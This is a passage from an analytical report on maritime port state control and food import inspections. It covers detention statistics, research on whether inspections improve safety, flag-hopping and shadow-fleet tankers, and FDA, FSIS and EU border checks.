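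| Year | Paris MoU inspections | Paris MoU detentions | Paris MoU rate | Tokyo MOU rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17,849 | 691 | 3.87% | 3.44% |
| 2017 | 17,928 | 698 | 3.89% | 3.00% |
| 2018 | 17,961 | 575 | 3.20% | 2.96% |
| 2019 | 17,918 | 536 | 2.99% | 3.13% |
| 2020 | 13,169 | 387 | 2.94% | 2.54% |
| 2021 | 15,402 | 538 | 3.49% | 2.31% |
| 2022 | 17,307 | 739 | 4.27% | 2.91% |
| 2023 | 16,779 | 647 | 3.86% | 4.32% |
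| 2024 | 16,509 | 666 | 4.03% | 3.71% |
| 2025 | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% | 3.53% |

The trend in detentions depends heavily on the starting year. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports that detentions rose about 70% over five years, but that period began during the pandemic, when detention rates were close to their lowest. The Paris MoU region had three fewer detentions in 2025 than in 2016, with 8% fewer inspections.

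Since 2023 the detention rate has risen in the Paris MoU region and fallen in the Tokyo MOU region. In the Black Sea it reached 6.78% in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. A general decline in the condition of the world's ships should raise the rate in every region. Worsening ships alone also can't easily explain the Tokyo MOU's jump from 2.91% to 4.32% in a single year, since fleets do not deteriorate that fast. Part of the jump probably came from inspectors returning to normal work after the pandemic.

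Detention rates are hard to interpret mainly because inspectors do not choose ships at random. High-risk ships accounted for 41% of the Tokyo MOU's inspections in 2025. Suppose a region has 100 bad ships, each with a 20% chance of detention per inspection, and 900 good ones, each with a 2% chance. If inspectors inspect every ship once, the detention rate is 3.8%. If they inspect the bad ships four times each and the good ones once, it is 7.5%. Better targeting therefore raises the detention rate even when the ships are the same, so the rate cannot give the share of substandard ships in the fleet.

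Rates also depend on how hard inspectors look. From September to November 2025 the Paris MoU and the Tokyo MOU ran a joint campaign on ballast water systems, which keep ships from carrying living organisms from one sea to another. Ballast water deficiencies rose from 965 in 2024 to 1,591 in 2025 in the Paris region and roughly tripled in the Tokyo region. The equipment is very unlikely to have got that much worse in a year. Individual inspectors also differ, because the rules let them judge whether there are clear grounds for a more detailed inspection and how deep an expanded inspection should go. The Paris MoU runs regular training to make inspections more uniform.

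The Paris MoU looked for a particular type of fault to explain its rising rate and did not find one. That would fit a general decline in maintenance, but also inspectors becoming a little stricter about everything, and neither explanation fits better than the other.

Comparisons between flags have the same problems, and the test behind the lists makes them slightly worse. The test treats inspections as independent, each with the same chance of detention. But a bad flag makes an expanded inspection more likely, which finds more faults, and a ship detained three times counts three times against its flag. These effects could easily explain a small gap, such as the one in 2025 between Panama (5.4%) and Liberia (4.7%), but could hardly explain the largest ones. All 85 inspections of Tanzanian ships that year found deficiencies and 24 ended in detention, while 271 inspections of Italian ships led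 to one detention.

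## Do port inspections make ships safer?

Port inspections probably prevent some of the worst accidents at sea, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the evidence has serious gaps. Detention rates depend on how inspectors choose and examine ships, so researchers have instead studied the number of deficiencies on the same ship at successive inspections, and accidents, which the industry calls casualties.

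### The same ship, inspected twice

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, applied Poisson models to 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration, covering 1996 to 2001, to estimate how the number of deficiencies on a ship varies with factors like age and flag. In 874 repeat inspections, the number of reported deficiencies was 63% lower at the next inspection.

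Some of this fall is very likely real, because inspectors order repairs and the next inspector checks them. But some of it may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of deficiencies an inspector finds depends partly on luck, such as which lockers they open. If every ship in a fleet averaged three deficiencies per inspection, the ships with six at one inspection would average three at the next, a 50% fall even with no repairs.

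If the ships in the repeat sample were typical, luck would cancel out, because lucky ships that looked worse the second time would offset unlucky ships that looked better. The ships probably were not typical. Port authorities used the number of deficiencies at the last inspection to decide which ships to inspect again, so ships with bad first results were more likely to have a second inspection.

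A later study by the same researchers suggests that chance probably explains much of the change in ships' results from one inspection to the next, in both directions. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) examined 42,071 inspections by 18 Indian Ocean countries between 2002 and 2009, of which 28,330 entered the repeat sample. Ships with deficiencies tended to improve, with more than 70% of gas carriers and about 55% of general cargo ships having fewer at the next inspection. But clean ships tended to get worse. Half of the bulk carriers with no deficiencies at one inspection had some at the next, compared with 58% across all bulk carrier inspections. A clean result was therefore a weak predictor of the next one, though some of those ships will have deteriorated in the meantime.

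Mejia and colleagues also studied whether the same kinds of fault recurred. A ship with a deficiency in its safety or fire equipment was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next inspection than a similar ship without one. The average chance was 36%. Faults in living conditions, structure and cargo handling were almost as persistent. Faults in certificates were much less so, probably because paperwork is cheap to correct. On ships more than 25 years old, faults in safety and navigation equipment were especially persistent, which the researchers attributed to the cost of repairs.

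This is consistent with the Swedish result, because a ship can have fewer faults overall and still fail again on the same worn-out equipment. But it does show that faults often remain or recur after inspectors find them. The researchers suggest that some owners knowingly leave a fault unrepaired when it is unlikely to lead to detention, as the deterrence formula would predict.

### How much depends on the inspector

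A deficiency count depends on what the inspector wrote down, and inspectors differ. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) covers 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 in 25 European countries. The data identified individual inspectors, so the analysis could account for the size of each team and its members' professional backgrounds.

After allowing for the kinds of ships each country received, countries still differed significantly in how often their inspectors recorded deficiencies and detained ships. Larger teams recorded more deficiencies and detained more ships, perhaps partly because authorities send more people to ships they expect to be in bad condition. Inspectors with different backgrounds also tended to find different types of deficiency, though this pattern was less consistent. These countries all apply the same EU directive,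 so differences between countries with less in common are probably larger.

Knapp (2007) found a similar pattern across regional agreements in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, a doctoral thesis based on about 183,000 inspections. Differences in the chance of detention came mainly from the port states and how they treated deficiencies, not necessarily from the ships' age, size, flag or owner.

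Differences between countries cannot explain the Swedish study's result, because it used one country's records. They could partly explain the Indian Ocean study's result, because its models of persistence did not adjust for the country of inspection. Australia carried out 56% of the inspections in that study, and deficiencies recorded there were more likely to concern safety and fire equipment than those recorded elsewhere. A ship that called in Australia twice might therefore have failed twice on its fire equipment partly because Australian inspectors check it closely.

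### Before and after the 2011 reform

*Comparative Analysis of the Impact of New Inspection Regime*, by Yang, Yang and Teixeira, compares the years before and after the Paris MoU adopted its risk scores in 2011 and concludes that the reform improved the quality of ships. It reports that the detention rate was steadier after the reform and averaged 3.6% from 2011 to 2018, down from 4.7% from 2005 to 2010. The yearly figures make the reform look less important than these averages do.

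| Year | Inspections | Deficiencies per inspection | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 21,302 | 2.93 | 4.67% |
| 2006 | 21,566 | 3.07 | 5.44% |
| 2007 | 22,877 | 3.27 | 5.46% |
| 2008 | 24,647 | 3.40 | 4.95% |
| 2009 | 24,186 | 2.97 | 4.38% |
| 2010 | 24,058 | 2.69 | 3.28% |
| 2011 | 19,058 | 2.66 | 3.61% |
| 2012 | 18,308 | 2.69 | 3.65% |
| 2013 | 17,687 | 2.77 | 3.78% |
| 2014 | 18,477 | 2.50 | 3.37% |

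The detention rate fell by two-fifths between 2007 and 2010, before the new rules applied, and stayed above its 2010 level from 2011 to 2017. Some owners may have repaired their ships early in anticipation of the reform, but the decline had begun by 2008, and the EU did not adopt its directive until 2009.

The reform could still have helped. Better targeting tends to raise the detention rate, so the fleet might have improved even though the rate stayed roughly level. The reform also clearly saved work, since inspections fell by 21% between 2010 and 2011 while detentions fell by only 13%. However, none of these figures measures accidents.

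### Inspections and accidents

The main study of accidents, Knapp and Franses's *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007), combined 183,819 inspections from several regional regimes over six years with accident records from three sources. It used logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once. Inspections had a measurable effect on very serious casualties, which include the loss of the ship, deaths and severe pollution, but not on serious or less serious ones.

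This pattern makes some sense, because a cracked hull or a broken fire pump can turn a mishap into a disaster, whereas many smaller accidents start with a mistake on the bridge that no port inspector could have predicted. But the comparison could be misleading in two ways.

One bias would make inspections look better than they are. A ship that sinks in March can't be inspected after that, so a study that counts inspections over a fixed period will find fewer of them among lost ships, even if inspections have no effect. This problem is worst for very serious casualties, the only class in which an effect appeared. Another bias would make inspections look worse than they are, because inspectors pick ships they suspect, and those ships have more accidents. The regression can adjust for age or flag, but not for rust that an inspector noticed from the quay. This could hide a real effect on less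 serious accidents.

Knapp and Franses (2008), in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, came closer to comparing similar ships. Of the 25,836 inspected ships they started with, 3,956 had had a casualty. They matched these 3,956 with "twins" of similar type, age and country of construction that had not. They also corrected for events such as a change of owner or flag, and limited the time between inspection and casualty to keep the timing relevant.

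Neither detention nor the time between inspections made a significant difference in most of Knapp and Franses's models. Inspections reduced the chance of an accident more in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia than in northern Europe, North America or the Caribbean. The researchers attribute this to poor coordination. Several regimes may inspect the same ship within a short time, and inspections after the first add little. If they are right, extra inspections help most where ships get few others.

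Their result on detention is harder to interpret. The twins were matched on age and type but not on condition, and detained ships were presumably in worse condition to begin with. If they went on to have about as many accidents as other ships, the repairs may have worked. Insurance data suggest otherwise, at least for smaller ships. The Nordic Association of Marine Insurers found in 2018 that ships under 10,000 gross tonnage were seven to nine times as likely to become total losses if they had been detained in the previous three years, according to TradeWinds. Old ships are both detained and lost more often, which must account for some of that gap. Even so, the gap suggests that inspectors are good at recognising dangerous small ships and that detention does not make those ships as safe as others.

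### What a fair test would need

Mejia and colleagues credit port inspections with a major role in the general fall in shipping accidents, but note that few studies have tried to measure it. The fall is poor evidence for port inspections in particular, because other things improved over the same period. The International Safety Management Code, a standard for how shipping companies manage safety, became mandatory in stages from 1998. Private firms also inspect ships on behalf of cargo owners, a practice called vetting. In the twin study, ships vetted by one such firm, RightShip, had a lower chance of an accident in every model. Vetting may have made them safer, or careful owners may have been more willing to accept it.

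None of these studies assigned inspections at random. The twin study, which has the best design, covers only ships that inspectors had visited, so it cannot show what happens to a ship that nobody inspects.

Comparing inspected ships with uninspected ones would not capture deterrence. If an owner replaces the lifeboats for fear of detention and the ship is never inspected, it counts as a safe uninspected ship. The more inspections deter, the smaller the difference between the two groups becomes. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare accidents, rather than deficiencies, across whole regions or periods with and without inspection.

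The Paris MoU's rules allow a better test of the direct effect. A ship with 5 risk points comes up for inspection much sooner than most ships with 4. Ships on either side of this cutoff should be similar, so a difference in their later accident rates would mostly reflect the extra inspections. Because serious accidents are rare, such a study would need many years of data.

### What an inspection is worth

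Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, estimate that, across five types of ship, an inspection saves an average of $70,000 to $190,000 and a median of $20,000 to $45,000. They combined data on more than half a million ship arrivals with the insured values of hulls, machinery and cargo, and with liabilities to third parties and for pollution.

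These are estimates of expected losses, so they depend on how much inspections lower the risk of an accident. If an accident would cost $20 million, for example, a saving of $100,000 means the inspection cut its probability by half a percentage point. Any bias in the estimated reduction in risk carries over to the savings.

The average saving was about four times the median, so a minority of ships produced most of the benefit. Savings were higher for older and larger ships. Choosing the right ships to inspect could therefore matter more than inspecting more ships.

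### The ships that inspectors miss

Inspectors often do not choose the ships that go on to have accidents. *Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests* (Knapp and van de Velden, 2024) combines 790,000 inspections from around the world between 2013 and 2021 with 50,000 incidents and details of 132,000 ships. Of the ships that had serious or very serious incidents in 2020 or 2021, more than 70% had not been inspected (in the same year as the incident, according to TradeWinds), and only 2.5% had been detained.

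That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a ship that ran aground in January had hardly any time to be inspected that year, and the pandemic disrupted inspections in 2020. Many ships also go uninspected in a normal year. The data contain about 88,000 inspections a year, and some ships are inspected several times. Judging the targeting would require knowing what share of ships without incidents also went uninspected. If that share was also close to 70%, inspectors were doing little better than choosing at random.

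Other evidence suggests that port inspections are poorly targeted, because past detentions are a poor measure of future accidents. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019) found a very low correlation between a ship's chance of detention and its chance of a serious incident. Inspection records can still help predict accidents. *Review of Ship Risk Analyses Through Deficiencies Found in Port State Inspections* (2025) reports a consistent link between deficiencies and risk, though its strength depends on the kind of deficiency and the kind of risk.

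In the European data of Graziano and colleagues, 15.7% of inspections of ships from the worst flags on the black list led to detention, compared with 2.7% for ships from white-list flags. Yet Knapp told TradeWinds that flags are "not really important in predicting future risks". Knapp and van de Velden found that the strongest predictors of inspection results included a ship's size, its age, its recent deficiencies and how long its owner and safety manager had been in business. The Paris MoU's risk score uses age but gives no points for size or for a newly founded company.

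In theory, better targeting of inspections could bring large gains. In *Ship inspection strategies* (2011), Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp studied more than 400,000 ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007 and found considerable potential for safety gains if ports took accident risk into account more explicitly. TradeWinds reports that a follow-up to the 2024 study suggests better prediction could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Both findings are calculated from past records, and no port authority has yet shown the gain in practice. They also concern only which ships inspectors reach, and the casualty studies only partly show whether an inspection then prevents an accident.

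Choosing ships by predicted accident risk could also weaken deterrence. If inspectors chose mainly by size and age, which owners cannot change, they might reach more of the ships that are about to have accidents, but a good inspection record would do less to reduce an owner's future inspections.

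## Do bad ships improve, or do they go elsewhere?

When inspectors stop finding a bad ship in their ports, its owner may have repaired it, perhaps because the registry insisted, or may have moved it to another flag, another region or a route without inspections.

The evidence suggests that some bad ships improve and others go elsewhere. The registries that most shipowners use now pass the Paris MoU's test, partly because of port inspection. But a small group of very poor ships keeps reappearing under weak flags, and hundreds of tankers that carry sanctioned oil have largely escaped European inspection.

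### How the big registries reached the white list

About three-quarters of the world's fleet now uses open registries, also called flags of convenience, according to Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states*. The three largest, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, are all on the Paris MoU's white list for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detentions per inspection | List |
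|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three big registries account for 35% of the region's inspections in those years, and the bottom three for 1.2%.

DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, finds that registries compete for the middle ground, where rules are cheap enough to attract shipowners and strict enough that ports, unions and trading partners accept the ships. Competition for owners gives registries a reason to loosen their rules, but a lax flag becomes less attractive if the ships that fly it are shut out. A registry that once offered low standards might therefore raise them.

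Since 2011, the Paris MoU's risk scoring has allowed only ships under white-list flags to qualify for the longest inspection intervals. This reward helps white-list registries attract careful owners. Panama's officials publicised their flag's return to the white list in July 2026, after a period on the grey list, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*.

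Panama did not need a better record to return to the white list than it had in 2017 to 2019, when it was also on the list and its detention rate was 5.2%. White-list ships as a group have done worse too. Inspectors detained them in 2.3% of inspections in 2018, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* (2019), and in about 3.2% in 2023 to 2025. Stricter inspectors could explain some of that rise, but the figures give little reason to think white-list fleets are still improving.

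A registry can also lower its detention rate without any ship getting better. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 ships are in terrible condition and have a 40% chance of being detained at each inspection, while the rest have a 3% chance. The registry's detention rate is 4.85%. If it expels the 50, the rate falls to 3%, but those ships are as dangerous as before and now need another flag.

### Other pressures on registries

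Open registries have always faced pressures besides port inspection. The International Transport Workers' Federation has campaigned against them since 1948, and DeSombre devotes one chapter to its work and others to fisheries bodies and industry.

Pressure from EU membership talks may also have done much to improve Malta's and Cyprus's ships. In 1999 British inspectors detained 129 ships, 62 of which flew the flags of Malta, Cyprus, Panama, Russia or Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, according to MarineLink's *Malta One Of Five Flags Responsible For Half U.K. Ship Detentions*. The European Commission promised to use the talks to make Malta and Cyprus tighten their standards, and both joined the EU in 2004. In 2023 to 2025 the detention rate was 2.8% for Malta and 3.0% for Cyprus, compared with 5.9% for Panama and 7.8% for Saint Vincent.

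All four flags faced European port inspections, but only Malta and Cyprus had to satisfy the Commission. Direct pressure on governments therefore probably had an effect that inspections alone did not. However, the comparison covers only four flags, and the 1999 detention counts do not show which had the worst ships, because a large fleet can have more detentions even if its ships are sound.

Sanctions have also changed which ships registries will keep. Panama began removing sanctioned ships in October 2024, after the US Treasury had listed some Panama-flagged vessels. By mid-2025, 73 sanctioned ships had left for other flags, many of which were fraudulent, according to Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* (2025).

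### What Chinese detentions did to Panama's fleet

On 8 March 2026 China began an intensive inspection campaign, while Panama was in dispute with the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison over the Balboa port terminal. Chinese ports detained 92 Panamanian-flagged ships that month, about 4.5 times the monthly average for 2025, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *No mass exodus from Panama registry yet despite China's inspection storm*, which reproduces a Lloyd's List report.

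Newsroom Panama's *China Loosens Controls on Panamanian-Flagged Ships* (2026) reports that 21% of China's inspections of these ships ended in detention in March, 37% in May and 10% in July, as talks between China and Panama on a maritime agreement advanced. *China rejects US, Panamanian claims of 'weaponising' ship inspections* (Cao, 2026) reports that China denies using inspections as a weapon and points to serious accidents involving Panamanian ships in its waters. Those accidents could justify extra inspections, but a fleet does not deteriorate and recover within five months, so the detention rate must mostly have followed Chinese policy.

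Owners were slow to react at first. Between 9 March and 8 April, 36 large cargo ships out of about 5,000 left the Panamanian flag. By December the registry had shrunk by more than 17% over the year, or about 1,000 ships, according to a maritime lawyer quoted in Panamá América's *Registro marítimo panameño cae más de 17% y pierde unas 1,000 naves* (2026). Panama's deputy foreign minister has admitted that the detentions contributed. Jiménez (2026) reports in *Las detenciones en puertos chinos golpean al registro de naves panameño* that the government also attributes the decline to its policy of preferring quality to quantity.

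Most of the first ships to leave Panama's registry did not go to worse flags. Seven of the 36 went to the Marshall Islands and six to Liberia, both of which had lower detention rates than Panama in Europe. But a source at a rival registry told Lloyd's List that many of the ships whose owners had enquired were too old for it or other mainstream flags, and that smaller registries might take them. If many ships did move to smaller registries, the detentions sorted Panama's fleet between better and worse flags without necessarily improving any of the ships.

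### Changing flag after a bad inspection

In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) tested whether owners change flag or classification society to avoid inspections. They used six years of inspection records for 7,500 ships and a bivariate probit model, which estimates two yes-or-no outcomes together and allows for unmeasured factors that affect both. Ships in relatively bad condition and ships that had changed before were more likely to change flag and classification society.

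Evasion could explain this result, but so could ship sales. Ships in bad condition are often old, and owners may sell them more often, which commonly brings a new flag. The result also doesn't show whether the new flags are worse.

The *Olga S* switched its registration from Saint Kitts and Nevis to Tanzania, which has a much worse record. Under current ratings, that change would add a point to the ship's risk score. An owner trying to avoid inspections would be unlikely to choose a higher score, so better registries may have refused the ship.

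A new flag does not erase a ship's history either, because a ship keeps its IMO identification number for life. In the Paris MoU region, its recent detentions also still count towards its risk score. In 2021 the United States expelled the Panamanian bulk carrier *Pan Jasmine* after inspectors in New Orleans found wood-boring insects in its packing timber. Within months it had a new name, *Ethra Gold*, and a new flag. Global Financial Integrity, a research group, describes the new flag as effectively clearing the ship's record with port authorities, which seems too strong for ports that check properly.

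The weakest flags have been hard to improve. The Comoros, Tanzania and Togo had the most bans in the Paris MoU region between 2016 and 2018. Togo's detention rate is now 13%, but the Comoros and Tanzania are still among the three worst flags. DeSombre's mechanism works on registries whose customers need to enter well-inspected ports without delay. A registry whose fees come from owners that other registries have rejected would lose those customers if it raised its standards.

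### Do poor ships move to other regions?

If poor ships leave one region for another, detention rates should rise where they arrive. Comparing regions requires care, because rates can be per inspection or per ship. The headline rates for all three agreements below are per inspection, though the Black Sea MoU also publishes a rate per ship. For the other two, dividing detentions by the number of ships inspected gives an upper limit on the per-ship rate, because a ship detained twice is counted twice.

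| Agreement, 2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Rate per inspection | Rate per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris MoU | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% | At most 4.7% |
| Tokyo MOU | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.53% | At most 6.3% |
| Black Sea MoU | 5,117 | 347 | 6.78% | 9.07% |

The Tokyo region has a lower detention rate per inspection than the Paris region but probably a higher one per ship, because its inspectors visit the average ship 1.8 times a year, against 1.1 times in the Paris region. The share of ships detained in the Tokyo region must be somewhat below 6.3%, since that figure counts repeat detentions, and *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* mentions 52 ships with at least three detentions within twelve months.

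The Black Sea has the highest rate on either count, and IIMS reports that its rate per inspection rose from 4.71% in 2024. Poor ships arriving from elsewhere in Europe could cause this. But an outflow of bad ships should have lowered the Paris MoU's rate, which also rose that year. The two regions also overlap, because Romania and Bulgaria belong to both agreements. The war in Ukraine could also have driven careful owners away from the Black Sea, leaving a worse mix of ships.

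Ships under black-list flags accounted for 6.1% of the Paris MoU's inspections in 2018 and 4.9% in 2023 to 2025. Some of those ships may have gone to other regions, but the mix of ports also changed, because Russia was among the countries doing the most inspections in 2018 and its membership is now suspended. To settle the question, researchers would have to track individual ships across regions by IMO number.

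### Tankers under false flags

The clearest case of ships avoiding inspection is the "shadow fleet" that carries sanctioned oil. Russia relies on more than 1,000 old, uninsured tankers to sell oil in breach of Western sanctions, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Cracks Down on Russia's Shadow Fleet* (2026). For comparison, Paris MoU inspectors boarded about 2,400 oil tankers in 2025, including those that also carry chemicals.

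Tankers that pass Europe's coasts without calling at a port are not inspected under the Paris MoU, and a ban from European ports does not affect them. The region's detention rate for oil tankers may be low partly because some of the worst tankers never call there.

Many of these ships also fly false flags, meaning that they claim a country's registration without its permission. Fraudsters have set up a ship registry for landlocked Malawi. The IMO counted 529 ships under false flags in April 2026 and 587 in late November, and nearly 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags (Schuler 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Some of the rise may reflect better reporting. No classification society had certified 356 of the 529 (Company of Master Mariners of Australia, *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*).

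Stricter registries probably contributed to this. *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance*, from the marine insurers' association IUMI, links the increase between 2022 and 2025 to mass expulsions by reputable registries and tougher enforcement of sanctions. Sanctioned ships also change flag faster than they used to. According to Lloyd's List, of the ships sanctioned in 2024 that had changed flag by mid-2025, 66% did so within three months, compared with 16% for those sanctioned in 2018. It also reports that the average delay fell from 85 days for ships sanctioned in 2024 to 45 for those sanctioned in 2025, but that fall is less reliable because the 2025 group had had only a few months to change flag.

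Tankers that avoid European ports still have to load and unload elsewhere, and ports in China and Singapore have detained some of them. But S&P Global (2025) found that inspection records in the Tokyo and Black Sea regions listed the flag a ship claimed without noting that it was fraudulent. A country can therefore get a bad record from ships it never registered. This might explain part of the Comoros's detention rate, since Lloyd's List links false flags to its registry, but only if the Paris MoU's records have the same flaw.

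European governments have begun to check these ships at sea instead. On the high seas only the flag state normally has authority over a ship, but the law of the sea lets a warship's crew board a ship they reasonably suspect of having no nationality. In August 2026 an Italian naval crew boarded the tanker *Sun*, which had a claimed registration in Cameroon and had sailed under false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin in 2025, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026).

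On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no valid flag. The force let the tanker sail on because the power to check a ship's nationality does not include the power to seize it for breaching sanctions, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). The boarding party examined the registration papers, a much more limited check than a port inspection. The naval force says such findings could help authorities act at a ship's destination port, but that depends on where the ship is going.

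France and Britain called a meeting in Paris for 4 December 2026 to consider more boardings and more pressure on flag states to remove shadow-fleet tankers from their registers. Removing them may push more of them to false flags, as Panama's expulsions did. It would also make them easier to board, since a stateless ship has no flag state to object.

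## How much do border checks on imported food catch?

Border checks directly stop only a small share of unsafe imported food. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) physically examines only about 1% of food imports, whereas inspectors in the Asia-Pacific board about two-thirds of the ships that visit each year. Border checks can still do some good because exporters risk losing the American market. The FDA has not measured how much illness its import controls prevent.

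The United States imports about 15% of its food, but 94% of its seafood and more than half of its fresh fruit, according to the FDA. Two agencies share the checks on these imports, and they work in very different ways.

### Two American systems

The FDA oversees most foods, including fruit, vegetables, seafood and processed products. A foreign plant can export them once it has registered and someone has given notice of the shipment. Leaman's *Understanding Foreign Supplier Regulatory Oversight in the U.S. Fresh Produce Market* explains that the FDA has no legal power to approve importers, products or shipments in advance. Food therefore enters unless the agency finds a reason to stop it.

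The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, regulates imports of meat, poultry, catfish and some egg products. It accepts them only from countries whose inspection systems it has judged equivalent to the American one. To check that a country still qualifies, FSIS reviews its documents, audits its system on site and looks at violations found at American ports, according to the agency's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*.

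FSIS inspectors check the meat again when it arrives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they check every lot's appearance, condition, certificate and label. A computer system assigns further checks, such as laboratory tests, based on the history of the product and the plant. About 65 inspectors do this work at some 113 sites, according to FSIS's *Import Inspection Student Notebook* (2022).

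| | FDA (most foods) | FSIS (meat and poultry) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may export | Any registered facility | Eligible plants in equivalent countries |
| Foreign plants | About 125,000 | About 1,300 |
| Check on arrival | Software screens everything, staff examine about 1% | Staff look at every lot and test some |

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Food and Agricultural Imports* gives the number of eligible meat plants. FSIS can look at every lot in part because it has about one-hundredth as many plants to deal with. The equivalence rule keeps most countries out, which is part of why there are so few.

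Inspectors cannot see salmonella by looking at the outside of a lot, so the meat system also depends heavily on its judgement of foreign regulators. FSIS used to audit each exporting country every year, but it cut this to once every three years around 2010, according to Bottemiller's *FSIS Makes Cut to Foreign Meat Safety Audits Public* (2013). The audits now follow no predictable schedule, according to Food Safety News' *Imported food requires country audits and individual inspections of foreign food facilities* (2025). A country's system could therefore get considerably worse before an auditor saw it.

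Refused meat may also be eaten in another country. According to FSIS, the owner has 45 days to destroy it, turn it into animal food or export it. Exporting it is a legal form of diversion, although meat refused only because of its label may be safe to eat.

The FDA also assesses foreign regulators, but rarely. It has recognised the food safety systems of Australia, Canada and New Zealand as comparable to its own, and carries out fewer routine inspections there. Mexico, which supplied 48% of imported fresh produce in 2024, has only a looser partnership with the agency.

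### The EU's layers

The EU's import rules depend on the food. Under its Official Controls Regulation, which has applied since December 2019, meat, fish, dairy and other animal products must come from an approved country and usually from an approved establishment. The European Commission sends auditors to check whether the exporting country's authorities supervise those establishments properly, and an official in that country must certify each consignment.

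The consignment then has to enter through a border control post. Staff check the documents and identity of every consignment of animal products and physically examine a share of them, normally from 30% for the riskiest foods to 1% for the safest. The share can fall further for countries with which the EU has an equivalence agreement. If a product fails, the next consignments from the same establishment face intensified checks.

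Most plant-based food doesn't go through these layers. Instead, the EU lists particular foods from particular countries, such as nuts prone to a toxic mould, and sets a checking rate for each, often between 10% and 50%. The Commission reviews the list at least every six months and can remove a food whose record improves. This gives a country's exporters of a listed food a reason to improve, but only as a group, as with ships that share a flag.

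### How the FDA chooses what to examine

The FDA counts imports in lines. Each distinct product in a shipment is one line, according to the FDA's *Imports Summary*. The agency's PREDICT software gives each line a risk score based on the type of food, the records of the companies and country involved, and anything odd in the paperwork. Lines with low scores and complete data can go through automatically. Staff review the rest and decide which to examine or sample.

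Physical examinations have not kept up with trade. The FDA examined 243,400 of 10.4 million imported food lines, or 2.3%, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Issues Annual Food Safety Report to Congress*. In fiscal year 2012 it examined 207,839 of 11.1 million, or 1.9%, according to Diaz Trade Law's *Did You Know*. By 2019 there were 17.7 million lines, and examining 1% of them would mean about 177,000 examinations.

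Cost is a large part of the reason. A field examination cost around $170 in those early reports, and a laboratory analysis around $2,800. At those prices, field examinations of every food line in 2019 would have cost about $3 billion, and laboratory tests about $50 billion. Congress gave the FDA's human foods programme $1.17 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the agency's budget request.

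With 1% coverage, random checks could stop at most 1% of contaminated lines, even if inspectors never missed anything. PREDICT should do better than chance, but even if it made a contaminated line ten times as likely as the average line to be examined, at least 90% of contaminated lines would still get through.

The FDA reports that its import reviewers, who now work as one national team, processed entries 66% faster with 20% fewer staff hours in the team's first four months. Faster processing was probably necessary, because import lines of all FDA-regulated goods rose from 58 million in 2024 to 75 million in 2025. But the reported gains measure how quickly staff decide, not how much unsafe food they find.

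The FDA refuses few lines of imported food. An unsigned post on a food industry forum, *FDA refusals of chinese imported foods Fiscal Year 2024*, gives 565 refusals among 3.7 million lines from China, or about one in 6,500. The source is weak, but even a precise refusal rate would be a poor measure of how much food is unsafe, for the same reasons that a detention rate is a poor measure of how many ships are unsafe.

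Refusal matters more as a threat than as a way to catch bad food. When the FDA has enough evidence against a company's products, it can put them on an import alert, the same kind of detention order it uses against drug plants that refuse inspection. The company or its importer then has to show that the food is acceptable, usually with laboratory tests. FDA's *Import Alerts Modified in the past 7 days* (2025) includes alerts for heavy metals, unsafe additives and badly processed canned food. For listed firms, the share of shipments checked rises from about 1% to nearly 100%, and the firms pay for the testing. This is close to Harrington's model, and it gives exporters who sell regularly to the United States a good reason to stay off the list.

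An exporter's risk of refusal also depends partly on other exporters' records. In *Reputation matters*, Jouanjean, Maur and Shepherd (2015) studied American refusals of food and agricultural products. A product was more likely to be refused if the same product from that country had been refused the year before. Refusals of related products from the same country, or of the same product from neighbouring countries, also raised the risk.

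Some of this extra scrutiny may reflect real hazards, since neighbouring farms can share water, pests and suppliers. If the rest is based on reputation, it slightly weakens deterrence, because careful exporters face more scrutiny when a neighbour fails. It could also push exporters in a region to monitor one another, but the refusal data can't show whether they do.

### Visits to foreign plants

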